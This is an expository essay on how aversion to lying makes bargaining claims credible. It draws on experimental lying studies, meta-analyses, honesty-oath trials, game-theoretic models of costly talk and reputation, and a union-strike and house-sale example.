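A seller's guilt about bluffing depends on what the buyer expected. It gives some protection to a buyer who trusts people in general and expects a fair price, but very little to one who expects a bluff, for the same reason that Chan got none from Hellmuth. Guilt is therefore a poor basis for credibility in trades where bluffing is already common, because the more people expect to lose money to a bluff, the less guilt anyone feels about bluffing them.

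Image concern depends on whether the claim looks suspicious and whether the truth might come out. If contracts like the seller's are rare, most people who mention one will seem to be bluffing, and an unbound seller who minds this will avoid making the claim. If contracts are common, her bluff will look less suspicious. Suppose a fifth of unbound sellers bluff where contracts are rare and half bluff where they are common. If every bound seller makes the claim, the likelihood ratio is 5 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the claim is stronger evidence where the buyer had less reason to believe it beforehand. This advantage shrinks if some bound sellers also keep quiet for fear of sounding dishonest, as the Madrid students who always said blue may have done.

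The buyer can also raise the seller's image concern by mentioning that he'll speak to the third party after the sale. The seller then has to consider that the buyer might find out no contract existed, even though it will be too late for the buyer to get a lower price.

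## How common and how strong the aversion is

A buyer needs to know how many unbound sellers will refrain from inventing a contract, whatever their reason. Lying rates ranged from 17% to 52% within a single experiment by Gneezy, so the buyer can't learn this from any one game. Since then, economists and psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on lying, many of them using a task in which nobody can catch an individual liar.

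### The private die roll

In Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's private die roll, the researcher estimates lying from a whole group's reports. Suppose 600 people roll and receive $1 for every point they report. About 100 should roll each number, give or take nine or so. If 190 report a six and only 48 report a one, roughly 90 of the sixes are false, but the researcher can't tell which ones.

Nobody who wants money has a reason to report a one falsely, so the 48 people who reported a one presumably told the truth. Since about 100 people rolled a one, about 52% of them must have lied.

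Abeler and colleagues pooled 429 treatments, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. To compare dice with coins and other devices, they scored each group on a scale from −1 (everyone reports the worst outcome) to +1 (everyone reports the best), with 0 for the average expected from honest reports. The average score was 0.234. With a die that pays $1 a point, that is about $4.09 per person, compared with $3.50 if everyone were honest and $6 if everyone claimed the maximum. On average, participants gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

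In some of these experiments, each person reported many coin flips, up to 60. Fewer than one participant in 20 claimed the winning side every time. This is hard to reconcile with Hurkens and Kartik's idea that some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the result. Nobody else loses money in these tasks, so the second group would have little reason to report a loss. If that group made up even a fifth of the population, a fifth of participants should have reported only wins. However, an unbroken run of wins looks suspicious, so people who care about their image may have reported a few losses to hide their lying.

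### How half can lie while most of the money goes unclaimed

*The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) covers a wider range of experiments. Its abstract gives the number as 565, but the analysis covers 558, with about 44,000 choices. Besides coin flips and die rolls, it includes the matrix task and sender-receiver games like Gneezy's. In the matrix task, participants search grids of twelve numbers for the two that add up to 10, then report how many grids they solved and take the corresponding pay.

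| Task | People who lied | Share of the available extra gain claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Sender-receiver game | 51% | 51% |
| Die roll | 52% | 30% |
| Matrix task | 48% | 17% |
| Coin flip | 30% | 31% |

The die-roll row seems to conflict with the finding that people leave most of the money behind, partly because its 52% comes from people who rolled the lowest number. They had the most to gain from lying, so Gerlach and colleagues treat the figure as an upper bound on the lying rate among all participants.

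The rest of the explanation is that many liars don't claim the maximum. Abeler and colleagues found that participants in almost every six-sided die experiment reported both fives and sixes more often than chance would predict. *Society can have a strong influence on how honest we are*, a University of Nottingham press release about an experiment in 23 countries, describes a common form of this, in which people who should report the first of two rolls report the better one. If everyone did that, the average report would be 4.47, and they would gain only 39% of the extra money available from lying. Yet five in six of those whose first roll was a one would have lied about it. Small lies can therefore be very common in a group that passes up most of the extra money.

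Liars in the matrix task held back even more. Dividing 17% by 48% suggests that they took roughly a third of what they could have claimed. In 91% of the matrix experiments nobody honestly solved every grid, so a perfect score would have looked absurd, and Gerlach and colleagues found that people claimed less where an honest top result was less likely. (Some of the false reports may also have been mistakes in counting.)

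A seller has either signed a contract or she hasn't, so lying about it is more like lying in the coin flip or the sender-receiver game, where no smaller lie is available. A person who reports her better roll did at least roll that number, but a seller who invents a contract has no such partial truth to rely on. Some people who fudge a die roll might therefore refuse to invent a contract, though none of these experiments tested that directly.

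### Stakes, harm and setting

In the studies that Abeler and colleagues pooled, the most a participant could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to $50, and behaviour hardly changed over this 500-fold difference. Gibson and colleagues' students did respond to how much money honesty cost them, perhaps because each student saw several amounts in a row, whereas most comparisons in the pooled data are between different people who each saw one.

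Gerlach and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether higher stakes increase lying. In sender-receiver games, each extra dollar the sender stood to gain was associated with about one percentage point more false messages. In 33 studies that randomly assigned people to high or low rewards, higher rewards again led to more lying in sender-receiver games but not in the other three tasks, and larger increases in the reward did not produce larger increases in lying. We can infer little from these results about the $1,000 at stake in a house sale, because a rise of one percentage point per dollar can't continue that far.

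Harm to the receiver had the opposite effect in sender-receiver games, where each dollar the receiver stood to lose went with about one point fewer false messages. The other tasks showed no such effect, but they seldom have an identifiable victim. When people haggle over a price, the seller's gain is the buyer's loss, so by these estimates the effects of gain and loss would roughly cancel as the sums grow. That is only a tendency across many experiments, and in Gneezy's game lying rose when he raised the gain and the loss together.

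Lying was less common outside the laboratory. On average, 49% of participants lied in laboratory experiments, 41% online or by telephone, and 26% in field experiments, which take place in people's ordinary surroundings. Field experiments used coin flips more often than sender-receiver games, which exaggerates the gap, but the field rate was still 15 points lower after Gerlach and colleagues adjusted for the type of task and other differences.

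This gives a buyer limited reassurance, because 77% of the experiments used students. In sender-receiver games, the rate of false messages was 18 percentage points higher among non-students than among students of subjects other than economics, and 26 points higher among online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The rate in these games was 14 points lower in the field than in the laboratory. A house seller is a non-student outside a laboratory, so the 18-point increase and the 14-point decrease nearly offset each other.

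Age and sex mattered less. About 42% of men and 38% of women lied. Each additional year of age lowered the chance of lying by 0.28 percentage points, or about 11 points between the ages of 20 and 60.

All of these figures may suffer from publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish striking results and leave others unpublished. Gerlach and colleagues found signs of it in almost every measure. Correcting for it raises the estimate of lying in sender-receiver games, lowers it for die rolls, and widens the gap between coin flips and the other tasks. Because the corrections go in different directions, a buyer can't assume that people are more honest, or less, than the published averages suggest.

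### Whether the averages mean anything

Joe, Leif and Uri (2023), the three writers of the research-criticism blog Data Colada, doubted that such averages should be calculated at all in *Meaningless Means #3*. They focused on the finding that more people lie about die rolls (52%) than about coin flips (30%), and looked up the studies at the extremes.

Gerlach and colleagues recorded 100% lying for one study in which German students chose between rolling a die in front of the experimenter to win €2 and rolling it in private to win €1. The only reason to choose the private game was to cheat, so everyone who chose it appeared to have cheated, but only 47% of the students chose it.

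Another entry of 100% came from 60 participants who each reported how many of four coin flips came up tails. Gerlach and colleagues' method uses only the lowest outcome, zero tails, which about four of the 60 should have gotten by chance. None reported it. Perhaps four participants got zero tails and all lied, but the data would look the same if only two had gotten it and both lied.

Other studies seemed to show no lying. In one, 12 Franciscan nuns reported dice rolls for a payoff. Fours and fives paid the most and a six paid nothing, and none of the nuns reported a four or a five. Another study offered participants a Lindt chocolate for reporting that a coin had landed on the winning side. Researchers ran it in 16 countries under three conditions, so it counted as 48 experiments in the average, almost a third of all the coin-flip experiments. Across the 48, 18% of people lied. Counting the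 study once would have raised the average share of liars in coin-flip experiments from 30% to 35%.

Joe and colleagues didn't think once was the right number either. They argued that there is no true proportion of chocolate studies, and that anyone could change the conclusion by running more die-roll experiments with nuns. An average over whatever experiments people happened to run doesn't estimate a fact about coin flips or human beings.

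In a reply that accompanied the post, Gerlach and colleagues admitted miscoding two conditions of one study and said they should have left out the study that let students choose their game. They corrected the data, kept only studies in which at least 20 people would be expected to see the lowest outcome, and accounted for experiments that came from the same study. The rates barely changed, at 30% for coin flips and 50% for die rolls.

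This shows that the errors had little effect on the averages. The larger objection still stands, and Gerlach and colleagues conceded much of it, writing that the result represents only the set-ups researchers had used up to that point. Sender-receiver games have the same problem, although the post didn't discuss them. The 51% figure for those games depends on how many researchers offered senders large gains and how many imposed large losses on receivers. The figures are still good evidence that many people decline to lie under a wide variety of conditions, but 51% is not the chance that a particular unbound seller will bluff.

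### Differences between countries

Honesty does not seem to be mainly a matter of national culture, so knowing where a seller grew up would probably not help a buyer much. Abeler and colleagues found no country whose average was above about 0.5 on their scale, so even where people lied most, they gave up about half of the possible gain on average. The University of Nottingham release likewise reports no blatant lying in any of the 23 countries.

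Researchers disagree about how much countries differ below that ceiling. Simon Gächter and Jonathan Schulz's 23-country experiment used die rolls and found more lying where corruption and other rule-breaking were more common. The study with the chocolates used coin flips and, as Gerlach and colleagues note, found no such link. PsyPost's *Individuals around world similarly dishonest* reports that Heather Mann and her colleagues tested 2,495 people in China, Colombia, Germany, Portugal and the United States and found similar levels of dishonesty in all five. Mann and her colleagues write in Behavioral Scientist's *Does Culture Shape Our Underlying Tendencies Toward Dishonesty?* that they recruited not only university students but also adults in coffee shops.

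The link with corruption may well be real for some kinds of lie. But moving the same kind of experiment from the laboratory to the field shifts the rate by 15 points, and a buyer can observe the setting of a negotiation more easily than the other party's culture.

### Honesty oaths

The buyer can also try to make the seller less likely to lie by asking her to declare, before she names a price, that she will answer truthfully. The declaration is as costless as the claim it is meant to support, so a purely selfish seller would make it and then lie.

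Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money in a sorting task, then reported their income and paid 35% of the reported amount as a tax to the Red Cross. Without an oath, 31.3% under-reported their income and 9.4% claimed to have earned nothing.

Ten of the oaths raised the share of income that people declared by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The most effective was a plain promise to "provide honest information when reporting my final income from the sorting task". It cut the share of under-reporters to 18.5% and the share claiming no income to 4.8%, and it worked better when people retyped it than when they ticked a box. Oaths that appealed to honour, character, trust or empathy had no clear effect. None of the forecasters, including the experts who helped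 design the study, predicted which oath would work best.

After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the 20 specially worded oaths beat a generic promise of honesty, and Zickfeld and colleagues did not test whether a reminder without any promise would have worked as well. An earlier meta-analysis of 124 effects found an average improvement of 0.27 standard deviations, but correcting for publication bias reduced this to as little as 0.14. Field trials on taxes, exams and insurance claims have found mixed effects or none.

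*Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2023), an earlier set of seven studies, also found a small benefit from oaths. In these studies, 7,566 people in Britain, the United States and Mexico played games in which they could lie for money, some of them on behalf of a partner as well as themselves. The oath reduced the odds of dishonesty by about a fifth for people playing only for themselves, but its effect was close to zero for those who also played for a partner. An oath might therefore restrain a union official or a seller's agent less than a seller acting for herself.

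### From lying rates to belief

Suppose, as before, that one seller in five is bound and that every bound seller says so. The table shows what the buyer should believe after hearing the claim if unbound sellers bluff as often as participants lied in each setting.

| Setting | Share who lied | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the seller is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender-receiver games | 51% | 2.0 | 33% |
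| Tax game, no oath | 31% | 3.2 | 44% |
| Coin flips | 30% | 3.3 | 45% |
| Field experiments, all tasks | 26% | 3.8 | 49% |
| Tax game, best oath | 18.5% | 5.4 | 57% |

The sender-receiver row is probably the closest to a house sale, since the seller speaks to a person who will lose what she gains. If she makes her claim in reply to a specific question, after promising to answer it truthfully, a ratio nearer the bottom of the table is easier to defend. But if only one seller in a hundred is bound, even a ratio of 5.4 raises the buyer's probability that this seller is bound to only about 5%.

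Buyers who rely on their own sense of how much people lie may overestimate it. *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior* describes an experiment in which people reported a die roll for up to 50 cents. Honest participants would have given up half of the maximum payoff on average, but the group gave up 31%. When the researchers paid them to guess what others would do, they expected their peers to give up only 13%. A buyer who thinks the same way will discount the seller's claim too heavily, unless haggling leads to far more lying than rolling dice does.

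## How a cost of lying makes a claim informative

How often speakers lie when nothing binds them to their claims depends partly on their listeners, because a bluff helps the speaker only if the listener gives in. A buyer's own behaviour therefore affects the lying rate, so he can't work out what to believe from the rate in an experiment alone. Game theorists deal with this by looking for an equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own.

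### A bluff with numbers

Suppose a union leader tells a manager that her members have voted to strike unless they get a certain raise, and that she has no power to overrule them. The members met behind closed doors, so he can't check. One leader in five really is bound by such a vote, while the other four would back down if he refused the raise.

The payoffs are made up to show how the reasoning works. The manager gets 4 if he grants the raise, 10 if he refuses and the leader backs down, and −10 if he refuses and the members strike. If he thinks she is bound with probability p, refusing gives him on average

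10 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 10 − 20p

This is 4 when p is 0.3, so he should grant the raise if p is higher and refuse if it is lower. Before the leader says anything, p is 0.2 and refusing is worth 6, so he refuses.

If lying has no cost, every unbound leader makes the claim, so it leaves p at 0.2 and he still refuses. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a similar result for costless messages of reassurance, which can't carry information when every type of sender wants the same response. An arbitrarily small cost is enough to make them partly informative, provided it is higher for some types than for others.

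Now suppose that half of the unbound leaders will not lie. As in the house seller's case, the claim raises p from 0.2 to 0.33. Refusing is then worth only 3.3, so the manager grants the raise.

He would still grant it if slightly more unbound leaders lied. Out of 100 leaders, 20 are bound and 80 are not. If a share s of the 80 lie, p is 20/(20 + 80s), which equals 0.3 when s is 0.58. The claim works as long as no more than 58% of unbound leaders lie. That limit falls to 26% if one leader in ten is bound and to 5% if one in fifty is. Since about half of the participants in sender-receiver games lied, the claim might work when one leader in five is bound and would probably fail in the other two cases.

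### When the cost of lying varies

We can give each leader a lying cost and let her decide whether to lie, instead of assuming that half of the leaders are honest. Suppose the costs are spread evenly between 0 and 20, and an unbound leader gains 10 if the manager grants the raise. If the manager always grants it on hearing the claim, the half of unbound leaders with costs below 10 will lie. His best response is to grant the raise every time he hears the claim. Neither side has a reason to change, so this is an equilibrium.

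If the gain from lying is 18 and the manager grants the raise to anyone who claims to be bound, 90% of unbound leaders would lie. The probability p that a leader making the claim is bound would then be only 20/92, or 0.22, and the manager should refuse. But if he always refused, nobody would gain by lying, only bound leaders would make the claim, and he should grant the raise.

The way out is for him to grant it some of the time. If he does so with probability q, a lie is worth 18q on average, and the share of unbound leaders who lie is 18q/20. He is willing to do sometimes one thing and sometimes the other only if both are worth the same to him, which requires that 58% of unbound leaders lie. So 18q/20 = 0.58, and q is about 0.65. (The manager needn't flip a coin. It comes to the same thing if 65% of managers give in to such claims and a leader can't tell which kind she is facing.)

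If people mind lying much less, the manager has to be much more stubborn. With lying costs between 0 and 2 and a gain of 10, the share who lie is 10q/2, which equals 0.58 when q is about 0.12.

| Lying costs | Leader's gain | Unbound leaders who lie | Chance that a claim is true | Claims the manager gives in to | Negotiations that end in a strike | Manager's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
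| None | 10 | 100% | 20% | 0% | 20% | 6 |
| 0 to 20 | 10 | 50% | 33% | 100% | 0% | 6.4 |
| 0 to 20 | 18 | 58% | 30% | 65% | 7% | 6 |
| 0 to 2 | 10 | 58% | 30% | 12% | 18% | 6 |

The claim is equally strong evidence in the last two rows, although people in the last row hardly mind lying. When the aversion is weak, the manager acts on the claim less often, and his refusals keep the lying rate down. So although larger sums tempt more people to lie, the likelihood ratio doesn't fall to 1, as it would if the manager always gave in. In this example it stops at 1/0.58, or about 1.7.

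The manager gains nothing from the claim in those two rows. He averages 6, what he would get by refusing everyone, because the money he saves on strikes goes to leaders who are bluffing. The bound leaders and their members benefit, since they get the raise more often without having to strike.

### Why the manager can't simply ignore the claim

With free lying, ignoring the claim is an equilibrium, because everyone makes it and nobody has a reason to stop.

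Even a small lying cost breaks the equilibrium in which both bound and unbound leaders claim to be bound and the manager ignores them. An unbound leader who lies to a manager who never listens incurs the cost and gains nothing, so she keeps quiet. A bound leader incurs no cost because her claim is true. If she still makes it, every claim the manager hears is true, and he gets −10 instead of 4 each time he ignores one.

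The weak point in this argument is that a bound leader also gains nothing by talking to a manager who never listens. If she stays silent, nobody makes the claim, so the manager never gets evidence that it is reliable and can go on planning to ignore it. Kartik points out an equilibrium like this in a version of his model in which speakers can stay silent at no cost, and notes that the D1 criterion, a standard test for implausible equilibria, rules it out. Under D1, the manager should attribute an unexpected claim to the type of leader most willing to make it. That is the bound leader, because an unbound leader would bear a cost of lying and so would need a better chance of being believed. In practice, a few bound leaders who mention the vote out of habit would be enough to give the manager evidence that the claim is reliable.

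Cheap-talk games typically have several equilibria. In *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) give the possibility of a small cost of lying as one reason to favour some over others.

### Degrees of commitment

Leaders are usually only partly bound. One might face an angry meeting if she settled for less, while another might have to resign. In Kartik's model, a speaker's type is a number t between 0 and 1, which we can read as how firmly she is bound. She claims to be some type m, and a false claim lowers her payoff by k × C(m, t). C grows faster as the claim moves further from the truth, and k measures how much people mind lying.

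In the example Kartik works out in full, the speaker loses

(a − t − b)² + k(m − t)²

where a is the type the listener takes her to be and b is how much more bound than the truth she would like to seem. I have set b to 1, so that even a leader who is completely free wants to pass for one who is completely bound.

Almost everyone exaggerates in this model. If everyone told the truth and the listener believed it, a slight exaggeration would cost almost nothing and bring a real gain, so people would exaggerate. The listener expects this and discounts what he hears, so anyone who tells the truth seems less committed than she is.

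For instance, when k is 4, a leader of type 0.5 claims to be 0.74, and the manager correctly concludes that she is 0.5. If she had claimed 0.5, he would have taken her for 0.28, so she has to exaggerate, and bear the cost of lying, to avoid being underrated.

The exaggeration eventually runs out of room. Each type has to claim enough to discourage slightly weaker types from copying her, so claims rise faster than the truth and reach 1 while there are still types left who need to set themselves apart. Kartik proves that for this reason no equilibrium in which stronger types make stronger claims can reveal everyone's type. In the equilibria he concentrates on, the lower types reveal themselves and the higher types all make the strongest claim. (A refinement proposed by Douglas Bernheim and Sergei Severinov rules out the others.)

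When k is 4, the dividing line is at about 0.62. A leader just below it claims to be 0.86, every leader above it claims to be 1, and no leader claims a value in between. The manager can only tell that a leader who claims to be 1 is somewhere between 0.62 and 1, or about 0.81 on average.

In Kartik's formulas, the dividing line depends on k. The table assumes types are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

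| Intensity of lying cost (k) | Leaders who reveal their type | Leaders who all make the strongest claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or less | none | 100% |
| 1 | 9% | 91% |
| 4 | 62% | 38% |
| 20 | 92% | 8% |

If people don't mind lying much, every leader says she is completely bound and the manager learns nothing. A moderate aversion to lying makes the weaker claims informative first. When a leader says that settling would be very hard for her, the manager can discount the usual exaggeration and work out how hard it would be. But leaders who are bound to different degrees all say that their position is utterly irrevocable, so he can't tell them apart. That claim still raises his estimate of how bound a leader is, from 0.5 to 0.81 when k is 4.

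The strongest claim may be less persuasive than a weaker one. In *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers*, Chen (2011) studies speakers who may be honest and listeners who may believe whatever they hear, and finds that a sophisticated listener may respond more moderately to a more aggressive claim. A plausible reason is that liars hoping for a naive listener tend to make the strongest claim, while more modest claims come partly from honest people.

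Naive listeners can also restrain exaggeration in some settings. An adviser who wants a client to buy a little more of a stock than he should won't greatly exaggerate its prospects, because he might believe her and buy far too much. Kartik shows that this risk works like a lying cost. It doesn't restrain a union leader, however, because a manager who believes her strongest possible claim does exactly what she wants.

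### Scales with no top

Claims crowd together in Kartik's model because they have a ceiling, but some commitment claims have no obvious ceiling. Our house seller says she would forfeit $5,000 if she sold for less than $19,000, but she could name any amount.

When claims have no upper limit, full revelation is possible. In *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) find an equilibrium in which every speaker exaggerates and a sophisticated listener infers the exact truth. This equilibrium exists even if speakers mind lying only slightly.

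In the worked example, the exaggeration starts at zero for the lowest type and climbs towards b/k. Suppose a seller wants the buyer to think her forfeit is $1,000 bigger than it is, so b is 1 (in thousands of dollars), and suppose k is 0.5. The exaggeration then approaches $2,000. A seller with a real forfeit of $5,000 says it is about $6,940, and a buyer who knows the pattern infers that it is $5,000. She doesn't go higher because her exaggeration is already so large that the cost of adding another dollar cancels out the benefit.

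A weaker aversion to lying makes sellers with large forfeits worse off. If k falls to a tenth of its value, their exaggeration becomes ten times as large. The cost they bear, k times the square of the exaggeration, becomes about ten times as large, even though each seller minds a given lie less. A buyer who takes the seller literally would overestimate the forfeit by $1,940 at the original k and by far more at the lower one.

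Kartik and colleagues stress that the result depends on having no upper limit. The seller's forfeit probably has one, since few buyers would believe in a $50,000 penalty on a $20,000 house. "I can't back down" has an inherent upper limit, because nobody can be more than completely unable to back down.

### When speakers mean different things by the same words

These models assume that both sides agree on what the truthful claim would be, but real speakers may not. One union leader might say that her hands are tied when two committee members object, while another might say it only after a formal vote, and neither would think she was lying.

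*Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) models each speaker as having a private anchor, the report she would make if she had nothing to gain. Her cost depends on how far her report is from this anchor, not from the truth. Two speakers in the same position make different claims because their anchors differ.

One effect of private anchors is to fill the gap in Kartik's model, where nobody made a claim between 0.86 and 1 when k was 4. The claims speakers make now form an unbroken range, but if the scale has a top, many speakers can still make the highest claim.

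Bertomeu also works out a case with no upper limit, in which speakers' real positions and anchors follow bell curves. His formulas give the following results if usage varies as much as real positions do and speakers would like to seem one standard deviation more bound than they are.

| Cost of departing from one's own usage | Share of the variation in real positions that claims convey | Average exaggeration, in standard deviations |
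|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 72% | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 9 |

In Bertomeu's model, claims become more informative as the cost of lying falls, as long as it stays above zero. When a speaker strongly dislikes departing from her own usage, her claims reflect her personal habits of speech, and the listener can't separate these from her real position. When the cost is low, she says whatever will give him the impression she wants, and that impression depends on her real position. He learns almost everything, but only because she exaggerates enormously and bears the cost of doing so. At a cost of exactly zero, the model becomes cheap talk again.

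This is less encouraging for the credibility of commitment claims than the table suggests, because Bertomeu's speaker, unlike a bluffing leader, wants to seem only somewhat more bound than she is.

*Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) comes closer to the bluffing leader's situation. Its speaker always gains from making a stronger impression. She may face a lying cost for departing from what the accepted language prescribes, and a deception cost for leaving the listener with a false belief. If she has only a lying cost, her claims carry all of the noise in the language. If she also has a deception cost, her claims become fully revealing as the lying cost shrinks towards zero, although her exaggeration again grows without limit. Bertomeu and Cheynel expect that a speaker in that position would refuse to communicate if she could.

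The two costs resemble two motives that experimenters have tried to separate, a dislike of saying false things and a concern for the other person. In this model, a leader who cares only about whether her words are true will exaggerate less, while the claims of a leader who cares about misleading the manager will be easier to interpret. It is doubtful that a union leader threatening a strike cares much about misleading the manager.

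All of these models also assume that the cost of a lie grows without limit as the lie gets bigger. Experiments on private die rolls give some support to a cost that is the same for every lie. According to Bertomeu, a 2026 paper by Caskey shows that capped penalties can lead the lower types to send the same message, and that under some conditions only two different messages can remain. That would resemble the union example, where a leader either makes the claim or doesn't.

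### What if the manager misjudges the leaders?

The union example assumes that the manager knows how lying costs vary among leaders, but real managers don't. Suppose the leader's gain is 10 and the manager believes that lying costs range from 0 to 20, when they actually range from 0 to 2. He gives in to every claim, every unbound leader lies, and his average payoff is 4, when he could have had 6 by refusing everyone.

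The opposite mistake hurts the manager much less. If he believes that the costs of lying run from 0 to 2 when they really run from 0 to 20, he gives in to only 12% of claims. With so little chance of success, hardly any unbound leaders think a lie is worth it, so 81% of the claims are true, yet he refuses most of them. He still averages 6.3, against 6.4 if he had judged the costs correctly, because so many unbound leaders now stay silent and back down. But 18% of the negotiations end in strikes that a better-informed manager would have avoided, and the members bear part of the loss.

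Lying costs that differ from person to person also make a claim harder to interpret. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies signals that people can inflate, some more easily than others. As the stakes rise, observers learn more from the signal about who is good at inflating it and less about the trait they care about. This suggests that when a fortune is at stake, a listener may learn from a commitment claim mostly that the speaker doesn't mind lying.

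Higher stakes don't always make a signal less informative. *Stakes and Signals* compares similar Brazilian students who took the same test either for school accountability, with little at stake, or for admission to top universities. When more was at stake, score gaps between richer and poorer students widened, which fits with wealthier students paying for preparation, but the scores also predicted college performance better. Preparing for a test may build skills that are useful at college, while a talent for bluffing has no obvious connection with having signed a contract, so I wouldn't expect higher stakes to make claims in bargaining more informative.

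### What if some bound speakers keep quiet?

Every bound leader in the example makes the claim, because telling the truth carries no lying cost. If leaders also cared about their image, some bound leaders might stay silent for fear of sounding like bluffers. If a quarter of them did, the manager would hear 15 true claims for every 100 leaders instead of 20, and the break-even lying rate would fall from 58% to 44%. With lying costs from 0 to 20 and a gain of 10, he would then give in about 88% of the time instead of every time.

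The leaders who kept quiet about their vote do worst, because the manager takes their silence as a sign that they will back down. They strike every time, and they account for most of the strikes, which rise from none to about 7% of negotiations.

### What if they meet again?

*Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei, 2020) models one patient speaker who faces a series of listeners. Each listener can see which of her past claims were true, but only she knows how much she minds lying.

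Suppose a speaker's claim is true in one encounter out of five. She gains 1 whenever a listener acts on it and loses her lying cost whenever she lies. If everyone knew that cost and it was less than 1, she could average at most 0.2, the same as if she always told the truth. Now suppose listeners think her cost might be as high as 0.8 when it is really zero. Pei's formula then gives a maximum average of 0.38. She reaches it by telling the truth until listeners take her for someone who hates lying, using that reputation to lie, and then rebuilding it.

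A record of honesty is weaker evidence than it looks, because a speaker with no scruples also has a reason to build one. But to build it she has to tell the truth much of the time, which she would have no reason to do in a single encounter. Both effects depend on listeners finding out afterwards whether she was really bound, and the manager who grants the raise may never learn whether the members voted.

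Pei also considers very honest speakers, whose cost of lying is greater than anything they could gain by it. The possibility of such speakers can leave dishonest speakers worse off. Moderately honest speakers can now do well by imitating the very honest ones, which limits how often they are willing to lie. Dishonest speakers then have fewer chances to lie while passing for moderately honest.

Repeated dealings can also sustain distrust. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020), in *A Reputation for Honesty*, study a firm that announces to each customer whether it will supply high or low quality. The firm may be honest, in which case it always does what it announces, or opportunistic. Customers can see whether it has kept its word in the past. In one equilibrium, customers assume that any firm announcing high quality is opportunistic and refuse to buy. An honest firm therefore announces low quality,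 delivers it, and earns nothing. Since honest firms never announce high quality, customers never see evidence against their assumption.

Fudenberg and colleagues show that this breaks down if, in each period, there is a small chance that the firm can supply only high quality and a small chance that it can supply only low quality. For example, a regulator's inspections might sometimes force it to supply high quality. An honest firm then sometimes has to announce high quality, so customers can no longer treat the announcement as proof of dishonesty. Each time they distrust it and the firm keeps its word, they gain evidence in the firm's favour, and a patient firm can count on earning close to what it would earn if customers believed it.

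## Promises about one's own future conduct

In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, a firm makes a promise by announcing which quality it will supply, and customers later find out whether it kept its word. A seller who promises to repair the roof before the buyer moves in can still make her statement true by repairing it, whereas nothing she does later can make a false claim about a signed contract true.

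A dislike of dishonesty can discourage a person from making a promise she doesn't intend to keep, and can also give her a reason to keep a promise when it falls due. If she has promised to repair a roof, we can write her dislike of breaking her word as an amount, b, subtracted from her payoff if she breaks the promise. If the repair costs $800 and b is $1,000, she repairs the roof. If b is $300, she doesn't, even though she may have meant the promise when she made it.

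Lying aversion gives a promise some of the force of a contract. In Schelling's example, a buyer bet money that he would pay no more than $16,000, so he would have lost the stake by paying more. Someone who breaks a promise also loses something, but usually less, and the listener can't see how much.

A promise, unlike a claim to have signed a contract, can be useful even if everybody makes it. Suppose that a third of sellers would repair the roof without promising to, and that half would do so after promising. The buyer then gains from asking for a promise, even though it doesn't help him tell sellers apart.

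### How much a promise changes

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) measured this effect in *Promises and Partnership* with students in Santa Barbara. Player A chooses between staying out, which pays both players $5, and going in. If he goes in, player B chooses whether to roll a die. If she doesn't roll, she gets $14 and he gets nothing. If she rolls, she gets $10, and he gets $12 unless the die comes up 1, in which case he gets nothing.

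Rolling costs B $4 and is worth $10 to A on average. A selfish B would never roll, so A would stay out, and both would end up with $5 when they could have had about $10 each. An A who gets nothing can't tell whether B failed to roll or the die came up 1, so B can break a promise to roll without A being sure of it.

In some sessions, B could first write A a message in her own words. In one set of sessions, A wrote to B instead. Charness and Dufwenberg also ran a harder version in which each player received $7 if A stayed out.

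| Payment for staying out | Who could write | Bs who rolled | As who went in |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Nobody | 44% | 56% |
| $5 | B | 67% | 74% |
| $5 | A | 39% | 67% |
| $7 | Nobody | 25% | 23% |
| $7 | B | 49% | 47% |

Messages from B raised the share of B players who rolled by more than 20 percentage points in both versions. Messages from A had no such effect, so the gain depends on B saying something about what she will do, not just on contact between the players.

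Charness and Dufwenberg then counted B's messages as promises if they stated an intention to roll. Across both versions, 79% of the Bs who promised rolled, against 33% of those who could have promised and didn't. Part of this difference is sorting, since a B who already planned to roll had good reason to say so. But sorting can't explain why the share of all Bs who rolled was 34% when nobody could write and 57% when B could, so some Bs must have rolled because of what they had written.

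The promises were also good evidence that B would roll. Of the 52 Bs who rolled after a chance to write, 38 had promised to (73%), while 10 of the 39 who didn't roll had promised (26%). The likelihood ratio is about 2.8, compared with 2.0 for false messages in sender-receiver games. An A who cares only about money should go in if he thinks the chance that B will roll is above 50% in the first version or 70% in the second. Without messages, the actual rate was below the threshold in each version. After a promise, the rates were 75% and 83%, so such an A should have gone in, and most As did.

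The Bs may have kept their promises because the experimenters might learn what they had done, a possibility that made people more honest in Abeler and colleagues' tests. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeats the game with a double-blind procedure and reports data statistically indistinguishable from the original. The motive therefore seems to be internal, although a test of this size could miss a small effect of being watched.

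### Keeping one's word or meeting expectations

Charness and Dufwenberg use guilt aversion to explain why B would give up $4 to keep a promise she wrote. If her promise raises A's confidence that she will roll from 40% to 80%, he expects about $8 instead of $4, and she would feel twice as guilty about leaving him with nothing. In this account, she doesn't have to care about the promise itself, only about what he now expects.

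Charness and Dufwenberg paid players to guess one another's beliefs, and the guesses fit this account. When staying out paid $5 and B could write, Bs who rolled guessed on average that As had put the chance of rolling at 73%, compared with 45% among Bs who didn't roll. The same pattern appeared in all five treatments. Charness and Dufwenberg also compared the sessions in which B wrote with those in which A wrote. Among Bs with similar guesses, those who had written were no more likely to roll, and Charness and Dufwenberg took this as evidence against a fixed cost of lying.

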